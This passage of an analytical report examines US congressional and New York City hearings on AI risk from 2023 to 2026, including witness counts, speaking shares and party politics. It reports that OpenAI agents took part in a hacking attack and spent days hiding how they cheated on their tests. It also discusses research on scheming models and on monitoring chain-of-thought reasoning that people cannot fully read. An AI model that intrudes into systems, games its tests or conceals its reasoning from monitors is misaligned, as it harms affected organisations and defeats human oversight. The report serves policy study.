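The panel adds three seats to both counts, more than any earlier hearing described here, though Bengio and Russell held a slightly larger share in July 2023, with two of the three seats. Unlike Sanders's private briefing, this session left a public record, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page links to written testimony.

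Altman would have added another witness to the broad count, but Hawley said he had declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation the previous Friday, five days before the hearing. It also said it had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers. That is the company's own figure and could include meetings with staff, but it shows that OpenAI had little need to testify to reach Congress. METR and Apollo, both much smaller, would struggle to get as many meetings.

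OpenAI's public position had changed since Altman told Cruz's committee in May 2025 that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, now wanted "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The company's proposals included testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, much of which the risk researchers at Hawley's hearing also wanted. They didn't necessarily include a regulator with the power to stop a release.

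### What Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo asked for

Painter's request was the mildest of the three. He wanted the government and AI companies to tell the public more about what advanced models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. He said agents now work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to watch them. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said policymakers needed reliable facts about what researchers had observed.

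He told senators that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the attack, and that agents had tried for days to hide how they were cheating on their tests (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). This was probably the most useful evidence a risk researcher had brought to a hearing since 2023, because a sceptical senator could accept it without accepting any forecast.

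The limits of METR's investigation also showed why Painter wanted more disclosure. Solender and Curi called the investigation incomplete and limited in scope, and Kokotajlo told the subcommittee that METR had spent six days at OpenAI and had been able to examine only one of several incidents. An investigator that needs a company's permission has a reason to keep its requests modest, though METR may simply have thought better information should come before tougher rules.

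Hobbhahn's company, Apollo Research, studies scheming. Saunders had warned the Senate in 2024 that future systems might scheme. Hobbhahn said researchers were already seeing it. He asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which qualified outsiders get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. He also wanted monitoring during training and after release, and rules to keep a model's chain of thought readable. Researchers read this text, which a model produces while working through a problem, for signs of deception.

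Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI was from reasoning in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said researchers had found the previous year that one OpenAI model's reasoning was not entirely in English and that people couldn't fully understand it. He knew of no reliable way to monitor such a system. Training another AI to translate its reasoning seemed "very brittle" to him, presumably because people would then have to trust the translator.

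Hobbhahn argued that AI's capabilities were growing faster than researchers' ability to control them. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) illustrates this with a test in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. These figures don't measure progress in controlling AI. Apollo offers a monitoring tool, so the company could benefit from some of the rules Hobbhahn proposed. Senators could reasonably have asked about this, as Ashley Hinson had asked Clark about conflicts of interest at Anthropic, though it doesn't make Hobbhahn's advice wrong.

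Kokotajlo, who asked for the most, had worked on forecasting at OpenAI before he resigned, partly because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to automate AI research, and gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. After that, he said, people would be like a board of directors for a company staffed entirely by AI systems, depending on the systems' own explanations of what was happening.

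He proposed requiring companies to disclose much more, including incident logs and how much computing power they devote to research on controlling AI, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He also proposed that the government push companies to use less of their computing power for AI research and development. He said recent estimates suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of theirs this way, and he gave 10% as an example of a lower share.

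The 10% figure would be much easier to debate than a general call to slow down. It is also much milder than the pause called for in the 2023 open letter, because companies could use the freed computing power to serve customers or study safety. But a percentage limit wouldn't stay restrictive for long, because a company using 10% of its computing power for research would be doing as much research as before the limit once its total had grown fivefold. Regulators would also have to separate research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable, and the two overlap. Limiting the absolute amount of computing power used for research would solve the first problem but not the second.

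Kokotajlo offered a test that avoids some of this. He said that if companies were really slowing down, the trend lines of progress towards automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic would bend downwards. The test would work only if outsiders could see the data, so his second proposal depended on the first.

### Hawley's case for liability

The day before the hearing, Hawley announced his own bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he planned to introduce with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would make AI companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. Prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place, according to the news site MeriTalk.

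He told the hearing he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and his argument didn't depend on it. He was annoyed that executives warned about the danger and then, he said, asked for an exemption from antitrust law and a part in writing the rules. He wanted to hold companies accountable instead of listening to "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". He was criticising the companies, not Painter, Hobbhahn or Kokotajlo, but he used the researchers' evidence about a recent attack and left their larger conclusion open.

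Hawley had settled on a remedy before the witnesses proposed theirs. In May 2023, sitting beside Blumenthal, he said he preferred lawsuits to a new agency. The witnesses can't have prompted his bill, which he announced before they spoke, and only one of the five, Ohm, made liability his main subject. Hawley's letter to Altman had also cited extinction estimates without endorsing them. Still, he gave three of the five seats to people whose main concern he declined to judge, which is unusual for a chair who wants only support for a bill.

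Hawley's slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", describes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Krishnan also described him as pushing for strict liability. The bill Hawley outlined was narrower, because victims would have to show recklessness, which usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Ohm wanted Congress to go further and impose strict liability when AI agents cause deaths, physical injuries or damage to critical infrastructure. He also pointed out that laws against hacking generally depend on proving intent, which is difficult when no person intended the attack.

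Companies have published several accounts of agents behaving badly, so they would find it difficult to deny knowing the risk. Cases under Hawley's bill would probably depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. METR's incident reports and Painter's request for public information would help a plaintiff on that question. A California lawsuit may test how far existing law reaches. On 29 September, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, asking a court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI told WIRED that the suit had no merit.

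Legal liability works well for the harms Hawley described, such as a hospital's computers crashing or a bank shutting down, but poorly for the researchers' worst fear. Nobody could sue after an extinction, and even a large company couldn't pay for damage worth many times its value. The fear of smaller lawsuits might still make companies more careful in ways that reduce the larger risk, as Hawley predicted. But Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo wanted outsiders to find problems before anyone got hurt, and a lawsuit normally starts afterwards.

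Blumenthal used the hearing to promote the bill that did address this, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley had introduced a year earlier. He also dismissed the voluntary safety accord that AI executives had signed at the White House the day before. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Blumenthal said companies could simply stop being morally bound.

The other Republicans who spoke worried mostly about China. Rick Scott of Florida returned to the subject several times, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said China wouldn't pause if America did. Gary Peters of Michigan, the full committee's senior Democrat, shared some of that concern. Gallego was skeptical and asked why a government that had restricted the internet so severely would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. It was a good question, but Beijing might control what agents do in China and still build powerful ones to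 compete abroad. Kokotajlo argued that slowing frontier AI development in America would also slow it in China, presumably because Chinese developers learn from American models.

Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked witnesses about transparency and incident reporting, which was some sign that Painter's approach could win support from both parties. Krishnan wrote that several lawmakers backed Painter's call for more public reporting. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Hawley could call witnesses, but the full committee's chair, Rand Paul of Kentucky, controls what it votes on, and a bill that changes liability and criminal law would normally go to the Judiciary Committee.

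### New York City's hearing on 5 October

Five days later the New York City Council held a one-day hearing with 14 scheduled panels, which included representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as well as critics and former staff of AI companies, Dugan reported for *The Wall Street Journal*. Coxon testified that humanity would more likely than not lose control to AI on the current path. Kokotajlo appeared again, by video, as did Alex Turner, who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind.

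Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked the executives to estimate the probability of the worst case. Schumer had asked a similar question in private in 2023, and nobody published the answers. In New York, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said publicly that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was acceptable. Menin also confronted the companies with Altman's recent remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits. Hawley had been unable to question Altman, who did not appear before him.

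The council was considering whistleblower protections and a city-run "kill switch". The kill switch may be mostly symbolic, because a city has far less power than Congress over models that companies train and run elsewhere. Menin hoped the city's bills could become a national model.

### Bills and plans since the attack

Several of the proposals that followed the attack resemble requests that risk researchers had made years earlier.

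| Proposal | Sponsors | Similar earlier request |
|---|---|---|
| Government power to shut down a model that is out of control | Lieu and Moran | A regulator's off-switch: Bengio and Russell, 2023 |
| Independent security audits | Six House members | Audits: Bengio, 2023; Toner, 2024 |
| Government tests before release | Warner | Proof of safety before release: Bengio and Russell, 2023 |
| Required tests and reports on catastrophic dangers | Senators of both parties | Tests for dangerous capabilities, with results reported: Bourgon, 2023 |
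| A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Sanders and Casar | A ban until scientists agree it is safe: Bourgon, 2023 |
| Civil and criminal liability for agents | Hawley and Murphy | Clearer liability: Bourgon, 2023; Toner, 2024 |

The resemblances are loose. A shutdown power is an obvious response to a runaway system, and Lieu could have thought of it without reading Russell's testimony. Sanders's proposal is more directly connected to the researchers, since he had shared a platform with Tegmark and interviewed Hinton before introducing it. Tegmark had joked in April that America regulates AI less than sandwiches, and Casar similarly said that advanced AI was less regulated than the average food truck, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*.

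None of the House bills looked close to becoming law before the campaign, and the bipartisan Senate bill on testing was even less advanced. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week, but The Straits Times found a few days later that nobody had published a text. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

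On 18 November, after the election, Senators Cantwell and Mike Rounds, who had co-hosted the Insight Forums, wrote to Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's AI task force. They warned that AI was helping people find and exploit weaknesses in software faster than the country could defend itself, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). They asked for strong security standards for autonomous agents, having called for a national strategy on AI safety in a letter the month before.

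Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The office found that each could be led within 12 hours to produce information useful for planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI replied that the office had tested an older version of ChatGPT. Hassan planned hearings on AI safety in the new Congress, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). The findings concerned people misusing AI, which senators could investigate without deciding whether AI might one day escape human control.

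## Comparing the cases: seats, speaking time and reasons for the shift

Hassan can promise hearings because her fellow Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. They will take over the committees in January, and lawmakers have been circulating AI bills in the meantime, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). By then Republicans will have chaired every committee for two years, a period that can be compared with the Democratic Senate of 2023 and 2024.

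### The events side by side

The table covers 25 events: 14 committee hearings, the nine Insight Forums and the two sessions that Sanders organised. A dash means no reliable figure or direct result is known.

| Date | Convener | Form | Seats | Strict count | Broad count | Members present | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Blumenthal (D) | Senate hearing | 3 | 0 | 1 | 13 | September framework with licences |
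| 22 June 2023 | Lucas (R) | House hearing | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 25 July 2023 | Blumenthal (D) | Senate hearing | 3 | 2 | 3 | – | September framework, without the off-switch |
| 12 September 2023 | Blumenthal (D) | Senate hearing | 3 | 0 | 0 | – | Still no bill text a year later |
| September to December 2023 | Schumer (D), with one Democrat and two Republicans | Eight closed forums | 148 | 1 | 4 | Over 65 at the first, fewer later | Roadmap of May 2024 |
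| 6 December 2023 | The same four senators | Closed forum on doomsday scenarios | 17 | 3 | 5 | 6 | Roadmap of May 2024 |
| January and April 2024 | Blumenthal (D) | Two Senate hearings, on journalism and election deepfakes | 8 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 4 June 2024 | Heinrich (D) | Joint Economic Committee hearing | 4 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 17 September 2024 | Blumenthal (D) | Senate hearing | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 spoke | Two related bills in 2025, neither passed |
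| 7 May 2025 | House Judiciary subcommittee (R) | House hearing | 5 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 8 May 2025 | Cruz (R) | Senate hearing | 4 | 0 | 1 | – | Promise of a bill to relax some rules |
| 25 June 2025 | Moolenaar (R) | House hearing | 3 | 1 | 2 | 14 asked questions | – |
| 3 March 2026 | Budd (R) | Senate hearing | 4 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 16 April 2026 | Moolenaar (R) | House hearing | 3 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
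| 29 April 2026 | Sanders (I) | Livestreamed panel | 4 | 3 | 3 | – | Private briefing in September |
| 16 September 2026 | Sanders (I) | Private briefing | 3 | 3 | 3 | One Republican, the rest nearly all Democrats | Bill to ban superintelligence a week later |
| 30 September 2026 | Hawley (R) | Senate hearing | 5 | 3 | 3 | At least 8 spoke | Liability bill, announced the day before |

AI risk researchers held nine of the 54 witness seats (17%) by the strict count and 13 (24%) by the broad one. Three of the nine were at Hawley's hearing, and excluding that hearing lowers the strict share to 12%.

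The count for Sanders's April panel requires judgement. Tegmark and Krueger clearly qualify. The count includes Zeng because he runs an institute for AI safety and, as Broadband Breakfast reported, had developed a benchmark covering 94 classes of safety threat. It leaves out Xue because his subject is AI governance in general.

Attendance at the September briefing is known only from press reports. NBC News, as cited in SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), reported that Sanders had invited members of both parties from both chambers, but that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came. So Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra mostly addressed people whose party already wanted more rules. Kennedy was probably their most useful listener. In 2024 he had asked former AI company staff what good a licence would do. After the briefing he said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming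 a superior, independent species would be worth taking seriously, though he thought Congress wasn't ready to attempt a global solution. He had also asked the Senate to pass his "kill switch" bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul objected.

The events in the table were chosen either because they were famous or because a risk researcher spoke, so the percentages almost certainly overstate how often Congress heard from such researchers. House and Senate committees held nearly three dozen AI hearings in 2023 by October, according to Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023). The table has four hearings from those months, and risk researchers took two of their 14 seats. If the other thirty or so hearings had three to five witnesses each, none of them risk researchers, the share across all the hearings was below 2%.

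Many AI witnesses had other concerns, as one hearing outside the table shows. Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, testified to the House Oversight Committee in March 2023, two months before Altman's hearing. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that she said the country lacked the guardrails, laws, public education and government expertise to manage AI. Neither count would include her, although she wanted regulation as much as most risk researchers did.

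### Speaking share

A witness's speaking share is the number of words they spoke divided by the number spoken by all witnesses at the hearing. The natural comparison is an equal share, which is 33.3% with three witnesses and 20% with five.

The first Altman hearing is the easiest to work through because Towards Data Science's *Decoding the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* gives a word count for each speaker. The counts come from a short program that assigned each paragraph of Hendrix's published transcript to its speaker and counted words by splitting the text at spaces. They include opening statements, answers and thank-yous, and a hyphenated term counts as one word.

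| Witness | Words | Speaking share | Share relative to an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 6,355 | 46.7% | 1.40 |
| Gary Marcus (New York University) | 5,105 | 37.5% | 1.12 |
| Christina Montgomery (IBM) | 2,162 | 15.9% | 0.48 |
| All witnesses | 13,622 | 100% | |

Senators spoke slightly more than half of all the words at the hearing, and their questions largely determined the shares in the table. Jason Matheny had five minutes for his opening statement to the House Science Committee that June, and it was about 610 words long. If the three witnesses in May each opened with about 600 words, their opening statements made up only 13% of what they said, and Altman spoke nearly four times as much as Montgomery in answering questions.

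The result also depends on whether one counts paragraphs or words. Senators turned to Altman most often, and the transcript has 92 paragraphs for him, 47 for Marcus and 36 for Montgomery. Marcus had 27% of the witnesses' paragraphs, less than an equal share, but his were much longer, so he had more than an equal share of the words.

No similar count is available for the September 2024 hearing, but Saunders probably had well under an equal share (25%) of the speaking time, because only Blumenthal questioned him.

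Speaking share is a weak measure of how well a witness did. A hostile question can produce as many words as a friendly one. When Ashley Hinson asked Jack Clark about Anthropic's conflicts of interest in 2025, his defence would have raised his share. Speaking share also doesn't reflect what the witness talked about. Altman spoke the most in May 2023, but when Blumenthal asked about his biggest nightmare, he talked about jobs. Counting particular words doesn't solve this. The article found that only 70 of roughly 29,000 words were terms such as "regulation" or "legislation", at a hearing that was almost entirely about whether and how to regulate AI. Its author then added "agency" to the list, since senators had often discussed regulation without using the word.

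Speaking at length did not guarantee that Congress would adopt a witness's proposals. Marcus used some of his 5,105 words to ask for an international safety laboratory, but the September framework did not include an international body. Montgomery said less than half as much, yet according to one study of the hearings, her preference for regulating uses of AI was close to Congress's position by the end of the year.

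Speaking share excludes written testimony, which staff may use more than anything a witness says aloud. Quick transcripts also contain mistakes. Hendrix dated the House Science hearing 22 July 2023, while the committee's charter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives 22 June. A wrong date doesn't affect word counts, but attributing a speech to the wrong person would.

Nobody can calculate speaking share for the Insight Forums or for Sanders's private briefing, which has no minutes, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Guests' accounts can describe the mood but not how long each person spoke. Capps, for example, told Fortune that he saw contention among the guests at the seventh forum but none among the senators.

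Hickok and Rotenberg go further and argue that the closed meetings helped to defeat AI legislation, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why Congress needed to act. They had asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold public hearings instead. Their case for a public record is strong, but the evidence that closed meetings affected legislation is weak. Blumenthal held six public hearings over the same two years, with transcripts and recordings, and his licensing plan didn't become law either.

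### The Chamber of Progress study

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that describes itself as centre-left, studied testimony from 28 AI hearings held in 2023. It used an AI topic model, a program that sorts text into subjects, to track how the discussion changed over the year and compare the parties. Ruth Whittaker, the policy manager who wrote the study, said lawmakers began the year with deepfake audio clips and talk of a new federal agency, but by the end had shifted their focus to "a risk-based, sectoral approach", which meant examining specific harms and their remedies (Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023)).

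The early part of this account fits the May hearing, which featured a cloned voice and enthusiasm for a licensing agency. The later part is much closer to what Ng and Montgomery wanted than to what Bengio and Russell wanted. If the account is right, the risk researchers were losing the argument about a regulator in 2023, more than a year before Republicans took the Senate.

The group that produced the study had an interest in that conclusion, because technology companies fund it and a single agency with the power to refuse licences would threaten them more than separate rules for medicine or banking. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, used to run Google's policy team, and its first backers included Amazon, Google, Facebook and Twitter, according to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). By 2025 its members included Apple and Andreessen Horowitz (Bloomberg Government's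 *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025)). The companies have no vote on its positions, but a group that depends on their money is unlikely to publicise findings that embarrass them.

A change in hearing topics may not mean that Congress changed its view. If the Judiciary Committee discusses an AI agency in May and the health and banking committees hold AI hearings in November, the topic model will show a move towards sector rules even if no member has changed their mind, because committees discuss the sectors they oversee. To show that Congress had changed its view, the study would have to follow the same members or the same committee through the year. Blumenthal moved in the opposite direction, supporting an agency more firmly in September than in May.

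The study also left out some hearings, since it covered fewer than Covington had counted by October. Its finding about the parties is easier to believe because it matches other evidence. Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, and Democrats to raise discrimination, misinformation and labour.

### FTX and the OpenAI board crisis

Some people who worry about AI risk suspected that two scandals had made it harder to win support for their views in Washington. One was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the best-known donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns. He had funded work on AI risk, given heavily to political campaigns and testified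 to Congress about cryptocurrency. Members of Congress who had welcomed him had good reason to be wary of the causes he supported.

The second scandal came a year later, on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the company's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Although the board hadn't given safety as its reason, many commentators blamed directors' links to effective altruism and their fear of advanced AI.

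The collapse of FTX did not stop Congress from inviting risk researchers. All the invitations in the table came after it. Blumenthal invited Bengio and Russell eight months later. Tegmark attended the innovation forum in October 2023, while Bankman-Fried was on trial and nine days before a jury convicted him of fraud.

The FTX collapse might still have led to fewer invitations for AI risk researchers. There is almost nothing from before it to compare, because most members became interested in AI only after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. Any damage from FTX began at about the same time as a surge in demand for AI experts, which could have hidden it. The collapse also removed a source of money for AI risk organisations, which could have reduced the number of researchers they had the staff to bring to Washington, even if no senator cared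 about the scandal.

Three independent risk researchers attended the forum on doomsday scenarios, 19 days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Their attendance is only limited evidence that the crisis did not hurt such researchers' standing in Congress. Schumer had chosen the subject by June, and his staff may have sent the invitations before the crisis, in which case withdrawing them would have been awkward.

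Helen Toner is a better test because she was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, and few people were more closely associated with the episode. Blumenthal invited her to testify ten months after the vote, and a Republican-controlled House subcommittee heard her in May 2025. Her time on the board was her main qualification for Blumenthal's hearing, and the crisis made her a more valuable witness for a senator who distrusted OpenAI.

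Members who liked OpenAI may have drawn the opposite conclusion, but they wouldn't necessarily have said so, and a staffer who left a name off a witness list would have left no record. The closest anyone came to an open complaint at these hearings was when Hinson asked Clark, an Anthropic executive, about the company's staff with ties to Open Philanthropy and the Biden administration. Her question was about the company's political connections, and she didn't mention FTX or Altman's dismissal.

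### Party control

The chair chooses most of the witnesses, so the change of majority in January 2025 is the obvious explanation for the shift that followed. Blumenthal, who had called both of the earlier hearings in the table with strict-count witnesses, then lost his chairmanship.

Risk researchers' share of hearing seats fell only slightly, from four of 30 (13%) in 2023 and 2024 to two of 19 (11%) from January 2025 to April 2026. One more researcher in the second period would have made its share the higher of the two. The subject of their testimony changed much more. Blumenthal asked Bengio, Russell, Toner and Saunders about danger and oversight, while Republican chairs later invited Toner and Beall to discuss competition with China.

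Party differences on AI had grown. In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. By 2026, among 256 members whom NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorted by their public statements and bills, nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical. The sorting was subjective, as the journalist acknowledges, and about a dozen Democrats moved out of the critical group after she asked members whether they agreed with it. Some were clearly uneasy about being seen as anti-AI. Still, a Republican committee chair was more likely than a Democratic one to want witnesses who talked about AI's benefits.

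But Democratic chairs often wanted such witnesses too. Six months after Martin Heinrich co-hosted the doomsday forum, he chaired a Joint Economic Committee hearing on how AI could fuel economic growth. According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, he introduced two of the four witnesses, so he probably chose them. Ayanna Howard, the dean of engineering at Ohio State University, asked for better AI education. Jennifer Gaudioso of Sandia National Laboratories, in Heinrich's home state of New Mexico, spoke about supercomputing.

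The other two witnesses argued against early regulation. Brian Miller, a hospital doctor and think-tank fellow, compared it to putting airbags in cars in 1920. Adam Thierer asked for a moratorium on new AI rules, which might also override state laws, almost a year before the House voted for one. The hearing could easily have taken place under Cruz, although the Democratic senator who presided knew the case for catastrophic risk well.

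The chair's party therefore mattered less than who the chair was. Among Democrats, Blumenthal focused on AI oversight, while Heinrich was more interested in research and growth. The Republicans Hawley and Cruz differed at least as much.

### Competition with China

Members worried about China well before 2025. Leach records that at Altman's first hearing Chris Coons, a Democrat, said the Chinese were insisting that AI reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how America could promote AI that strengthened open societies. Lucas opened the House Science hearing by citing how many AI papers Chinese universities produced. At Heinrich's hearing Thierer said that if fear-based policies held back American AI, "then China wins".

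The worry became more urgent in late January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which competed well with leading American models. A House Science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek on 8 April, according to the R Street Institute. A month later, Cruz told Altman and the other executives that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, accepted that there was a race but told them "we need to understand what we're racing for" (The Independent's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*).

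The release of R1 and the Republican takeover of the Senate came in the same month, so their effects can't be separated by date. The Chamber of Progress found that Republicans already talked about China more than Democrats did in 2023, so giving them the committee chairs would have produced more hearings on China even without DeepSeek.

Risk researchers still got seats at hearings despite concern about competition with China. Beall got one at Moolenaar's hearing because he had something to say about that competition, and he used part of his time to warn about losing control of superintelligence. But the concern about China changed the argument researchers had to answer. In 2023 Bengio and Russell could ask for an off-switch without first explaining why it wouldn't let China win. By 2025 any proposal to slow companies down immediately met the objection that it would, and Clark and Beall built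 their testimony around that objection.

### The return in September 2026

When Hawley invited Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo, Republicans still held the Senate and Trump was still president. FTX and the board crisis were still part of the record. Members also still worried about China, since Liu reports that senators at the hearing split over whether slowing down would give it the lead. Because none of these conditions had ended, the three explanations cannot account for the return unless something else had become more important.

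The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two AI hearings that Hawley chaired under the same majority. In September 2025 he invited parents whose children had died, and in September 2026 he invited three people who worked on the loss of control over AI. The Hugging Face attack came between the two, and he named the second hearing after the problem the attack had exposed. He had also moved the subject from a Judiciary subcommittee to one responsible for homeland security, where an attack by AI agents was a more natural topic than licences or liability law.

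Cruz's position also shifted. In 2025, as committee chair, he had asked Altman how harmful it would be to require approval before release. According to SBS, he told NBC News in September 2026 that he hoped his committee could approve a bill dealing particularly with catastrophic risk, and that he had been working closely on it with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican leader. It wasn't clear whether they could reach a bipartisan agreement.

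Public opinion may have mattered as much as the attack. An AP-NORC poll that month found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, AP reported. By 11 September, with elections less than two months away, senators from both parties were separately demanding information from OpenAI (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026)). Senators would have had reason to call METR's president whether they wanted to show voters concern or to understand the attack.

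The timing shows that neither a Republican majority, nor fear of China, nor an old scandal was enough to keep risk researchers out. All three may still have reduced the number of invitations in 2025, and the attack may then have outweighed them. One hearing called by one unusually critical Republican is too little evidence that his colleagues would now invite the same people.

Hearings in 2027 will provide more evidence, but they won't isolate the effect of party control. Democratic chairs will be choosing witnesses for the first time since the attack, so an increase in risk researchers could come from the attack or the change in party control. The historical pattern Ban and colleagues found also predicts slightly more think-tank and university witnesses once a Democratic House faces a Republican president. The most informative cases will be hearings on subjects the attack didn't touch, such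 as jobs or health care. Lawmakers haven't decided whether to create a Senate committee to consolidate work on AI regulation, according to AP. If they create one, its chair could choose most of the Senate's AI witnesses.
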